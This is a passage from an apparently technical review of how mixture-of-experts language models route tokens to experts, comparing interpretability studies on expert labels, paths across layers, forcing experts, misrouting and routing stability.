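In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee describe a much more orderly pattern. They argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical names or continuing a phrase after "and", rather than in subjects or particular tokens.

Part of their case comes from probes trained on the neurons inside experts to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs or mathematical fractions. A single neuron was enough to detect a concept more often in MoE models than in dense ones. They take this as evidence that experts mix fewer concepts. But for each concept they used the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE has about three times as many neurons to choose from as the dense OLMo-7B. Each expert's probe also received only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert.

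To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens of text for the 40 passages where each expert had the most effect, measured by the length of its weighted output. They gave Gemini 3 Flash 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a label of 3 to 12 words. Gemini then judged whether the label fitted ten more of the 40 passages and ten passages on which other experts were active. The researchers did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

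Expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE scored a perfect 1.0 with a label about closing LaTeX environments, and its output strongly promotes closing braces. Herbst and colleagues checked whether its input is equally specialised by comparing the tokens it receives with the layer's average. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixtures. With the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups, the divergence was 0.065 for the tokens the expert receives and 0.349 for the tokens it promotes. The router sends it nearly the same mixture of tokens as the other experts, so the label describes the expert's output much better than its input.

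Another expert, in layer 14, promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games but mostly receives connecting words such as "and" and "of". One in layer 9 receives fragments of Asian and African names, with an input divergence of 0.176, while its output is less distinctive, at 0.130. The label corresponds to a clear preference in the mixture of tokens the expert receives only in this last case. These divergences ignore context, though, so the router could still choose the LaTeX expert for ordinary letters inside formulas.

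Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict an expert's behaviour on new text. For 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini wrote sentences in which the expert should activate at one word and promote another. For example, at "the" in "address the elephant in the room", one expert should promote "room". The router consistently chose the expected experts for these sentences, and in most cases they were among the eight that contributed most to the target word.

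The routing result is more informative than the ranking. Only eight experts process each token, so any chosen expert with a positive contribution is automatically in the top eight. The control is also weak, because the router left the expert out in 80% of cases on sentences written for other experts, while choosing eight of 64 experts at random would leave it out in 87.5%. The routing result is still good evidence that the labels identify some of the inputs that cause the router to choose these experts, but it doesn't establish how many other inputs do.

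### Why the scores are not comparable

In a test by Lasy and colleagues, the method of Herbst and colleagues scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8 for most OLMoE experts. Differences between the two tests can explain much of this gap.

The share of positive examples has a large effect. If it is p, and a description correctly identifies a fraction r of the positive examples and wrongly accepts a fraction a of the negative ones, then

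F1 = 2pr / (p(1 + r) + (1 − p)a)

A model that always answers "active" has r = a = 1. Its F1 is 0.67 when half the examples are positive, as in the test by Herbst and colleagues, and 0.26 when 15% are, as in the other test. A useful description with r = 0.8 and a = 0.2 also has a much lower F1 on the other test, 0.55 compared with 0.80 on the balanced one, even though it is equally good in both. The average precision and recall of RouterInterp on gpt-oss-20b would correspond to an F1 of roughly 0.72 on a balanced test.

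The positive examples also differ. Herbst and colleagues took them from the same 40 strongest passages that supplied the evidence for the label, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token routed to the expert. If the load is even, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of two million tokens, but the 20 passages behind its label contain at most 640 tokens. A label can fit the strongest passages perfectly and miss nearly everything else the expert receives. In the test by Lasy and colleagues, the labels for 19% of OLMoE experts scored exactly zero because they were too narrow.

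The instructions to the scoring model also differ. Herbst and colleagues asked whether the highlighted tokens fitted the label, while Lasy and colleagues warned their scorer against false positives and said that a shared word or topic was not enough. Scores from the two studies therefore can't be used to rank the methods against each other. The scores within Lasy and colleagues' test can be, but only on predicting when the router chooses an expert, which is what RouterInterp was built to do.

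Narrow labels failed even in the easier test. For an OLMoE expert that favours action verbs after words such as "can" and "to", Gemini wrote a label about verbs of achievement and overcoming. Every passage the scorer accepted was correct, but it found only one in ten of the correct passages. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts have only one function, and they recommend treating labels as tentative summaries.

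### How far the accounts conflict

Distinguishing an expert's selection from its effect resolves much of the disagreement. A router could choose an expert for many unrelated kinds of token, while the expert changes the residual stream strongly for only one of them. RouterInterp would then give the expert a long list, Herbst and colleagues would give it one short label, and both would be accurate. To find out how common this is, one could score the short labels on tokens from the whole range of output strengths and see where they stop being accurate.

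*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures experts' effects, using sparse autoencoders with about a million features trained on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a weighted sum over experts, each feature's strength splits exactly into one contribution per chosen expert, plus a constant. At layer 30, the largest contributor supplied 51% of the positive contributions to a feature on average, while the largest routing weight averaged 23%. In each layer, 57% to 62% of features had exactly one major contributor, meaning an expert that supplied at least a fifth of the feature's total.

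GPT-5.5 described samples of the features to which each expert in layer 30 was a major contributor, and most experts' features concentrated on a few themes. One expert mainly handled Java and Android code, another front-end web code, and a third geography and weather. These roles are narrower than the usual domains, but most experts still fall somewhere between a single domain and an arbitrary collection. An average expert in that layer is a major contributor to about 9,000 features, so a summary of the most frequent words could miss many small, unrelated roles. Zhuo and colleagues measured what experts contribute after selection, so their results don't show why the router chose them.

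Published accounts still differ on what an expert is selected for, but the evidence favours a mixture of inputs with something in common. The inputs may also be more alike than they look. Wang and colleagues argue that expert use follows the arrangement of hidden states. If so, a list that looks arbitrary to a reader may describe states that are close together along the directions the router uses. Lasy and colleagues raise the possibility that a router groups inputs because they require the same operation. Clustering written descriptions would miss both kinds of similarity.

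An F1 near 0.5 also leaves much of the routing unexplained. At the average precision and recall for gpt-oss-20b, a description correctly matches about ten of the 15 positive passages and wrongly matches about 11 of the 85 negative ones. Some of these errors may come from the scoring. When two people judged 150 examples, they agreed with each other on 81% and with the scoring model on 86%, so the descriptions are open to interpretation.

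Turning features into words seems to lose more. Classifiers given all the active features predicted routing best at layer 20, with an F1 of 0.79. RouterInterp's descriptions scored lowest at that layer, with 0.45. The tests aren't identical, because the classifiers predicted single tokens, but their baselines are similar. A description names the features that favour an expert without giving their weights, and it leaves out most of the features that count against it.

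A description of one expert also leaves out the other experts the router could choose. A token can fit that description closely and still go elsewhere because four other experts fit it better, and no description of a single expert, however detailed, can predict this. Ye and colleagues go further and propose that, rather than describing individual experts, we describe the path a token takes through many layers.

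## Sequences of experts across layers, and what forcing them changes

A path through several layers can be specific even when every expert on it handles many unrelated kinds of token, because few kinds follow the whole path. Suppose text contained 1,000 equally common kinds of token and each layer divided them at random among 32 experts. Each expert would receive about 31 kinds, but only about one kind would visit both a given expert in one layer and a given expert in the next.

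The number of possible paths grows quickly with the number of layers. If we record only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, nine layers with 32 experts each, as in gpt-oss-20b, allow

32⁹ = 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion

different paths. One choice provides at most five bits of information and nine provide up to 45, more than enough to identify any token in the vocabulary.

However, a path can be specific to one kind of token without reflecting meaning. The grouping in the example was random, yet two layers were enough to isolate one kind of token. A long enough path is specific to a single occurrence. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) ran 7.18 million tokens through a model with 24 layers of 16 experts and counted 6.26 million different paths. At least 85% of these paths must have contained just one token, so they couldn't mix meanings. To find groups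 of tokens, researchers have to use a shorter band of layers or combine similar paths.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. Random routing would produce the same result, because 7.18 million tokens can occupy only a tiny fraction of roughly 10²⁹ paths. The repeated paths are better evidence of structure, since random routing would produce almost no repeats. Some of these repeated paths mainly process punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained".

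One experiment used a variant of the model in which neighbouring layers share a router. From early in training onward, this variant was restricted to the paths that were most frequent at that point. With 500 paths, average benchmark accuracy was 48.9%, about the same as the 48.7% without any restriction. With only ten paths, it was 46.2%. Much of the variety in paths may therefore be unnecessary, at least in a model with 0.9 billion parameters.

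### What tokens on a shared path have in common

Ye and colleagues use the colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B to illustrate their case for paths. They had language models write texts in which a colon marks a type in code (as in "a: int"), introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes. The same token followed different paths in the three roles, so its ID alone can't have determined the path.

However, the example doesn't isolate the colon's role. Type annotations occur in code, introductions usually in prose, and the colon in a time follows a number. The router can't use the text after the colon, so it has to rely on clues like these. A router that responded only to a preceding number would separate times from the other two roles. Adding football scores and Bible verses, in which a colon can also follow a number, would test whether the path depends on the colon being part of a time.

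In gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found groups of related words from three languages that share a path through the middle layers. Chance can't easily explain these groups, because if routing were even and independent across nine layers, only one or two pairs among the ten million tokens they analyzed would share a path. The groups fit Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that translations use similar experts in the middle layers. But Ye and colleagues selected the groups they present, so the examples don't show how often a path groups words with the same meaning.

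They also clustered hidden states by either the router-visible or the router-blind part. Ten tokens from a visible-part cluster included 4.3 distinct tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for a blind-part cluster, so the blind-part clusters mostly contain repeats of one token.

As with the probes, the small size of the visible part could explain some of this difference, because keeping only a few random directions would also blur the distinctions between tokens. But random blurring should make clusters less coherent, and Ye and colleagues report that clusters from the visible part were more likely to have a single meaning than clusters from the full state. This second result is more informative, but it relies on automatic scoring. A better check would use human ratings and include clusters from a random subspace of the same size for comparison.

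### Forcing tokens onto a path

The choice of experts affects a model's overall performance. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts in every layer of their ordinary model, perplexity rose by more than 5,000%. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use particular paths to test whether those paths have specific effects.

To build a path, they ran a few example tokens through the model, recorded the highest-scoring expert for each token in every layer, and took the most common expert in each layer. During generation, they added a constant, usually 8, to the score of each layer's path expert. This made it one of the eight selected experts, and the router still chose the other seven. As a control, they gave the same boost to a randomly chosen expert in each layer.

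They started with colons in type annotations and forced the model, in layers 8 to 39, onto the path that colons usually take in clock times. Without forcing, the model wrote types such as "float", and digits made up 0.09 of the characters. That share rose to 0.79 on the clock-time path and was 0.02 on a random path. The clock-time path mostly produced strings of digits such as "188108824081" and "843.01 in,002" rather than times.

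They then tried to change the subject of a text. They built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it in layers 16 to 31 while the model continued 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". Chinese and English words share no tokens, so repetition of the words used to build the path can't explain an effect on English. The text hardly changed, but English religion words were about seven times as probable as on a random path, and words from a separate list of religion words were 12 times as probable. The probability of English religion words was also higher than on each of 30 other random paths.

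Random paths are a good control for general disruption, but they make the effects look larger because a random path can lower the probability of the target words. The share of digits was 44 times that on the random path but nine times that of the unmodified model. The probability of religion words rose from 0.12%, apparently the figure for the random path, to 0.83%. In another experiment with 60 prompts, the unmodified model gave religion words a probability of 0.29%, which would make the increase over the unmodified model about threefold.

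Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the text because each digit makes another more likely. When they forced only the first four of 12 generated tokens, the share of digits still reached 0.60, so the model must have kept writing digits after the forcing stopped. They suspect that religion words don't do the same, but they didn't test this. The low probabilities alone may explain the difference. If each token has a 0.83% chance of starting a religion word, a text of 20 tokens will contain one only about 15% of the time.

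For most subjects, forcing had no reliable effect even on probabilities. In a comparison of nine concepts, forcing the religion path made religion words 20 times as probable as they were on a random path. The increase was to 6.3 times for money and 2.4 times for law, though the law path had no effect on a separate list of legal words. The paths for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect. Neither the rarity of a concept's words nor the distinctiveness of their internal representations predicted how the concepts ranked by effect size.

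Religion words may simply be easy to promote. Compared with a random path, the nature path raised the odds of religion words about fivefold and lowered those of nature words by a third. But the money path raised the odds of money words more than those of words for other subjects, so at least one other path had an effect specific to its subject.

### Middle layers, expert weight and other models

Forcing worked best in the middle layers. For the colon, forcing the middle layers gave clock-time tokens a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for early layers and 0.09 for late ones. For religion, forcing had an effect only in the two middle blocks of eight layers. Bandarkar and colleagues likewise improved mathematics answers only when they changed the middle layers, and promoting experts specialised in particular languages made results worse.

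Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its term in the softmax by e⁸, or about 3,000, so an expert that would have had 1% of the weight ends up with 97%. In these experiments the target expert's weight rose to about 0.96, so the other seven experts contributed very little. An expert that is naturally the first choice has a weight of about 0.42. At a boost of 6 the target already had the highest score in every forced layer, but raising the boost to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

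To separate the effect of an expert's identity from that of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced religion experts and random experts into the selection at a range of weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the religion experts raised religion words to 3.5 times their normal probability, while random experts didn't raise them. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Random experts that matched the religion experts in how often the router selects them, or in the size of their output, also had smaller effects than the religion experts. An expert's identity therefore seems to determine which words become more likely, while its weight determines the size of the increase.

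The evidence at realistic weights is weaker than this suggests. Rescaling raised the nominal weight of 0.42 to 0.55, which is still more than the router's first choice normally receives. The effect on the separate list of religion words was also not statistically reliable.

The results also varied widely between models.

| Model | Concepts with their own path, out of six | Probability of religion words relative to a random path |
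|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1× |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3× |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2× |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that the effect of forcing depends on whether a concept has its own path. These figures don't support this, because Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest distinct paths but the second-largest effect.

The boost also had a side effect in OLMoE. Because the model doesn't rescale its selected experts' weights, the boost raised their total from about 0.4 to 0.98 and made the layer's output much larger. Forcing the clock-time path then had no effect on the share of digits. After Athmaram and colleagues restored the normal total, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28, but only four of 40 outputs began with a valid time. The probability of religion words stayed slightly below its normal level.

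Forcing tests whether a path can change the output, but not whether the model needs that path in normal use. To test the latter, Athmaram and colleagues removed one target expert at one layer when the router had selected it without any boost. This harmed predictions about religion and time no more reliably than removing a comparable expert did. Other experts may compensate for a single missing one, and the researchers have not yet tried removing whole paths.

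### From an expert's effect to the router's input

Forcing an expert bypasses the router's usual calculation, so it can show what the choice of expert does but not what information normally leads to that choice. Suppose a router sends every colon after a number to the clock-time experts, whether the text gives a time, a score or a Bible verse. Forcing other colons onto those experts would produce digits whether the router responds to the preceding number or to the notion of time. An experimenter can tell these possibilities apart only by changing the text or the hidden state and letting the router choose.

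An expert's effect can be only loosely related to its input. In the small model built by Ternovtsii and Bilak, the average cosine similarity between the direction an expert responds to and the one it writes along is 0.16, and for 62% of experts it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The router uses separate vectors to select experts, so the words an expert promotes are an even less direct guide to why the router chose it. When Ternovtsii and Bilak pushed the routing towards an expert that promotes words about time, those words became more likely for 98% of 44 prompts, including some on unrelated subjects, such as "The recipe calls for".

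Forcing a router's choice also changes the hidden states that later routers receive, so those routers may choose different experts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much of an intervention's effect depends on these later changes. In Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, they replaced experts in two or three layers at the last token of multiple-choice questions and recorded how the model's preference between two answers changed. When they made later layers keep their original experts, the average size of the change was still 91% of its normal value in Qwen3.6 and 93% in Gemma 4. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require later routers to switch experts.

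Switches can still matter for an individual question. When Xu and colleagues used gradients to predict each effect of forcing an expert, their average error in Qwen3.6 fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 once they held later expert choices fixed. Forcing even one expert can therefore produce sudden jumps in the result, caused by later switches.

### Comparing the chosen experts with alternatives

Researchers can also use forcing to test whether a different choice of experts would have improved the model's prediction. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* did this with correct mathematics solutions that the models had written. At one token and one layer, it replaced the selected experts with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size, sampled from the 32 highest-scoring experts with a preference for higher scores. It then ran the remaining layers and recorded the probability of the next token in the solution.

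The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternatives.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's choice | Probability with the best set | How often the router's choice was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
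| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

For most tokens, the choice of experts hardly affects the prediction, but for the hardest ones, the best set of experts raised the probability of the next token by 20 percentage points. The increase was smaller in the first and middle layers, at 11 and 13 points. In the last layers, it was 12 points for gpt-oss-20b, 21 for OLMoE and 25 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

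The paper concludes that the router is "uninformative" on hard tokens, but the comparison relies on hindsight. If the probabilities varied randomly around 40% with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest of 32 would average about 61%, even if no router could have identified it in advance. The paper acknowledges that the next token in the solution may be only one of several good continuations.

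The 0.8% figure is also misleading, although it is below the 3% expected by chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own preferences, so the router's choice will probably be near the middle of the group and rarely the best or the worst. It ranked among the ten best sets for 37% of the hardest tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance.

There is nevertheless a good reason to expect some poor choices, because training doesn't directly compare the selected experts with the others. For a selected expert j, the prediction loss C changes with the expert's score at the rate

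∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(h) − y)

where y is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training raises the score if moving y towards this expert's output would lower the loss. For an unselected expert the derivative is zero, however useful its output would have been. Load balancing can bring neglected experts into use, but it depends on how often the router uses them and not on how well they predict. The router can still learn indirectly from similar tokens that went to other experts.

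To test whether the router could make better choices, the paper retrained only the last layer's router on about 2,000 solutions, favouring alternatives that had predicted the next token better. On competition mathematics, both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. The experts and the earlier layers hadn't changed, so the hidden state must already have contained information the router could use to choose better.

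But the retraining didn't close the gap between the router's choice and the best set of experts on hard tokens. On the original Qwen3 solutions, the probability of the next token with the router's choice fell from 37.5% to 35.0% for the hardest group, and the gap grew from 19 to 22 points. The groups changed slightly after retraining, but the result makes it unclear why the model solved more problems.

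Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found larger gains from retraining routers. They trained the router to use experts for each question in proportions similar to those for related questions that the model had answered correctly. On MMLU, DeepSeekMoE's accuracy rose from 46.2% to 56.8%, compared with 49.3% after ordinary router training. Accuracy reached 63.8% when routing weights were fitted separately to the correct answer for each question. A real router could not be expected to match that figure, because it must choose experts without knowing the answer.

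Different routing can also improve a model without using more information about the input. In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave each expert a fixed bonus based on how much removing it harmed predictions on difficult tokens. Like a balancing offset, this bonus adds no information about the token. They also moved some expert selections from one layer to another, keeping the total about the same. Factual accuracy rose by 3.1% on average across three benchmarks.

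These experiments suggest that trained routers don't make the best use of the hidden state, but they don't show which information the routers underuse. A retrained router may use new directions in the hidden state, or it may weight the directions it already uses better. Comparing the row spaces of the router matrix before and after retraining would help distinguish these explanations.

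## Stability of routing under rewording, generation and altered input

Adding a vector d to a token's hidden state changes the gap between the scores of experts i and j by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · d. The shortest change that closes the gap points directly against wᵢ − wⱼ, and its length is

(sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

If the routing margin is 0.7 and the difference between the two router rows has length 1.4, the flip distance is 0.5. With a margin of 0.07 and the same row difference, it is 0.05. The two experts on either side of the cutoff aren't always the closest to swapping. Another pair with a gap of 0.9 and a row difference of length 3 has a flip distance of 0.3.

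Random noise usually has to be much larger than the flip distance, because most of it points in directions that don't affect the gap. In a state with 2,048 entries, a random change typically has about 1/45 (1/√2048) of its length along any given direction. Such a change would need a length of about 23 to close the gap of 0.7.

Near-ties become more common as the number of experts grows. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models that split the same total expert capacity into different numbers of experts and always selected a quarter of them. Choices with a margin below 1% of the spread of that token's scores made up 2.7% of the total with eight experts and 23% with 64. Independent scores drawn from a normal distribution would give about 2.5% and 18%, so most of the increase comes from fitting more scores into the same range.

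In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) added noise to the token vectors in Granite-MoE-3B just before one layer's attention, and compared the experts that the layer selected with and without the noise. The overlap fell sharply at noise levels they call minute, but the noise was larger than that word suggests, because they set its standard deviation in each entry as a fraction of the whole vector's average length. In a vector of 1,500 entries, a fraction of 0.005 adds noise about 19% as long as the vector, and 0.01 adds noise about 39% as long.

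The least stable layers were the first two, the last four and some in between. Li and Wicker also built routers that model uncertainty in the scores, and report 38% greater stability under noise. But stability alone isn't a sign of good routing, because a router that sent every token to the same experts would be perfectly stable.

### Rewording and shared words

Few studies directly measure how many of a text's experts stay the same after paraphrasing, typing errors or a change of prompt template. Translation has received more attention, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that routers in the middle layers choose similar experts for a text and its translations.

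*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) compares paraphrases with translations to find the experts behind a piece of knowledge, rather than to test routing stability. Its method uses differences in how a model answers equivalent questions. With 11 English wordings of each question, it identified experts for 47 questions in one comparison and 56 in another. With 31 translations, it identified them for 125 and 102. The paper attributes part of the difference to the similar sentence structure of English paraphrases, because of which the model tends to answer all of them correctly or all of them incorrectly. Consistent answers don't establish consistent routing, since different experts can lead to the same answer.

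*Remoe* (2025) reports that prompts closer in meaning use more similar experts. Its plot compares one test prompt with 15 others in a small model, GPT2-MoE. Prompts with similar meanings usually share words, which could explain the pattern.

The best evidence on shared words comes from research on keeping frequently used experts in fast memory. In *Reproducible Evaluation of MoE Expert Caching*, Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B six kinds of request, such as legal work and equipment maintenance. At first, all requests of one kind used the same template. The model often began by continuing the template, so different requests led to the same text. In one category, four of 16 requests produced identical 63-token outputs.

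The experts used for two maintenance requests had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.229, compared with 0.078 for requests of different kinds and an expected 0.03 for two random sets of eight experts. Among pairs of maintenance requests whose outputs had the same token at fewer than 5% of positions, the average was 0.092. Repeated text therefore explained about 90% of the extra similarity between maintenance requests relative to requests of different kinds.

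Some similarity remained after Zhang varied the templates. Office and legal requests scored 0.144 and questions about documents scored 0.119, compared with 0.077 for requests of different kinds. The remaining similarity could reflect subject matter, but shared vocabulary could still contribute. Two legal texts can both use "contract" often but at different positions, and a position-by-position comparison would miss that overlap.

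Zhang also tested the template's effect directly by presenting the same source material in either varied templates or one fixed template. The test measured the percentage reduction in distinct experts used by a batch of similar requests compared with a mixed batch. Over roughly the first 16 generated tokens, this reduction was 19 to 32 percentage points larger with the fixed template, depending on the kind of request. Changing the template also changed what the model wrote, so the result combines the effects of the prompt and the response.

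Changing an instruction seems to affect routing less than changing the task. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) added wording that made a model decline ordinary coding and translation requests. Adding it produced a Jensen–Shannon divergence in routing of 0.035 for coding and 0.010 for translation, while switching between the two tasks changed routing much more. They conclude that routing mainly follows the content of the request. But the requests kept most of their words when the instruction changed and few when the task changed, so vocabulary could also explain much of the difference.

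A better test would compare a sentence with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence that shares as many words with the original as the paraphrase does. If the paraphrase had more experts in common with the original, shared words couldn't be the reason.

### Shuffled and reversed text

Shuffling a text changes its order but not its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues shuffled and reversed 16 sequences of web text and measured router confidence. They defined this as the highest softmax probability the router gives any expert, averaged over tokens. Confidence was lower for the altered texts than for the originals.

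A router that used only token IDs would be equally confident on scrambled text, on average, because it contains the same tokens. The drop in confidence is therefore good evidence that word order affects the scores, although it doesn't show how many selected experts change. Wang and colleagues suggest that confidence drops because the hidden states of scrambled text vary less along the directions the router responds to most strongly. They confirmed this weaker alignment for reversed text.

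### Different solutions to the same problem

Different solutions to the same mathematics problem are a loose kind of rewording. Wang and colleagues compared how three MoE models routed solutions that 60 language models had written for 30 problems from a 2025 competition. For each solution and layer, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections.

Wang and colleagues found that different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of these experts, measured by Jaccard similarity. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

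The 60% is hard to interpret without a chance level, which they don't give. If two random sets each contain a fraction q of the experts, their expected similarity is about

q / (2 − q)

If a model uses its experts evenly, 80% of them account for 80% of the selections, which gives a similarity of 67% by chance. If half the experts account for 80% of the selections, the similarity expected by chance is 33%. A similarity of 60% could therefore be high or unremarkable, depending on how unevenly the models use their experts.

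Every comparison also keeps either the problem or the author fixed. Adding pairs that differ in both would show how much each contributes. All the problems come from one competition, so even solutions to different problems share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The results suggest that an author's style and method affect routing about as much as the particular problem does, but they don't show that subject matter is unimportant.

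### From prompt to generation

Routing on a prompt does not always predict routing on the response. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned MoE, three pairs of requests. One pair asked for different concepts in the same style, another for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the third for solutions in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within every pair while the model processed the prompts. As it generated the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others.

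This is unsurprising if routing depends on the current text, because a short instruction such as "answer in French" hardly changes the prompt but changes almost every token of the answer. Three pairs are too few to show that prompt routing can't predict answer routing, especially since routing varied so little between the prompts. But the experiment shows that similar routing on prompts doesn't guarantee similar routing on answers, which is also true of the late layers of gpt-oss-20b.

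### Flips without any change of text

Routing can change even when the text and the model's weights stay the same. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different software adds numbers in different orders. When two experts have nearly equal scores, this small difference can change which one is chosen.

The problem has received most attention in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates a model's responses and another computes its weight updates. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that the two programs can select different experts for the same input, which makes their output probabilities diverge further. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using responses to 2,048 mathematics problems.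 In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 6,000 positions in responses by Qwen1.5-MoE.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that selected a different set of experts, average per token | About 6 of 48 | 3.7 of 24 |
| Tokens with a difference in at least one layer | 94% | 92% |
| Share expected if layers differed independently | Over 99% | 98% |

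The last row suggests that flips cluster, with some tokens having many and others none. The rates look high partly because replacing a single expert counts as a different set. If each affected layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B replaced one of its eight experts, the two programs would still agree on more than 98% of the selections. A disagreement of less than 2% is far too small to explain the context effects in earlier experiments. For example, when Hayashi and colleagues compared the same token in different programs, three of the eight experts changed at layer 20.

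Small routing differences can still matter for the output. Ma and colleagues forced the training program to reuse the experts chosen during generation. This reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much the training and generation programs' predictions differ, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. For a dense Qwen model it was 0.00064, so routing differences accounted for most of the MoE's extra discrepancy. Yu and colleagues found that MoE predictions differed more than a dense model's even at tokens where all layers chose the same experts. They suggest that routing changes at earlier tokens may be responsible, since attention carries their effects to later tokens.

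*Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that routing also drifts in reinforcement learning, because the weights change after the model generates a response. If training reuses the old experts, the experts that the updated router would have chosen are not trained on that response. The paper's method instead discards the 8% of responses with the largest drift and lets the current router choose experts for the rest. When generation and training ran in parallel, average peak accuracy on two mathematics tests was 4.5 points higher than with reused experts. The drift score compares total expert use over a response, so it misses changes that cancel out, such as one token moving from expert 1 to expert 2 while another moves from expert 2 to expert 1.

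Rounding has a much larger effect when it acts throughout training. Xin trained a 25-million-parameter model repeatedly from the same starting weights and on the same data, changing only how the work was divided between processors. At step 16, at most 0.1% of routing choices differed from the original run. Almost all of these were near-ties, with a median margin 380 to 700 times smaller than that of unchanged choices. But each changed choice sent a training update to a different expert, and the runs diverged. By the end, 92% of routing choices differed, while prediction loss stayed within the range that different random seeds produced. In this small model, at least, the assignment of tokens to particular experts depended partly on chance during training.

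### Routers that receive more context

Some designs try to make routing more consistent by giving the router extra context. One such router, MCF-MoE, works in three steps (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts*).

1. It combines the token's current state with a weighted average of the most similar tokens just before it.
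2. It uses the result as an attention query over the states of the current and earlier tokens in the previous three layers.
3. A linear map turns the output of this attention into expert scores.

The current state therefore affects the scores only by determining which earlier states receive attention. The scores are no longer a linear function of the current state, so the split of that state into router-visible and router-blind parts doesn't apply.

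To test consistency, Huang and colleagues used a separate language model to group tokens by meaning, then measured the normalised mutual information between a token's group and its first-choice expert. They subtracted the value they got after shuffling the experts among tokens. MCF-MoE scored 0.143, and the best of three alternative routers scored 0.077. Occurrences of the same token probably often fall into the same group, so a router that followed token IDs closely could also score well. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether paraphrases go to the same experts.

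The design may also improve prediction, but the size of the gain is unclear. In the main comparison on Wikipedia text, perplexity was 26.0 with MCF-MoE and 47.0 with a standard router. In an experiment with only 20,000 training steps, the figures were 27.8 and 29.1. The standard router did much better in the shorter experiment, which is odd, and the smaller difference seems more credible. Removing the neighbouring tokens raised perplexity by 0.7, and removing the earlier layers raised it by 0.3.

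*Mixture of Debaters* (2026) instead bases each choice on a sliding window of tokens, in an eight-expert model that answers questions about images. Neighbouring tokens had different first-choice experts 39% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random, even routing. The best window covered 16 tokens. Neighbouring windows of that length share 15 tokens, so some of this stability comes from the overlap. The steadier routing did not lower accuracy, which at 37.9% was the highest of the routing methods compared.

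### Edits that leave routing unchanged

Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states, a method called steering. In an MoE, this vector may also change which experts the router selects. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by removing the router-visible part of the vector u before adding it:

h′ = h + (I − P)u

For the toy state (3, 1, 5, 0), suppose u is (1, 0, 4, 0). Adding all of u would change the scores from 6, 2 and 4 to 8, 2 and 5. RARE adds only (0, 0, 4, 0), so the scores stay the same.

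The selected experts still process the edited state, so their outputs change and later routers may make different choices. RARE corrects this in selected later layers. It first runs the model without the edit and records the state h₀ that reaches each of these routers. In the edited run, it replaces the state h′ with

h₀ + (I − P)(h′ − h₀)

This restores the original scores and keeps the router-blind part of the edit.

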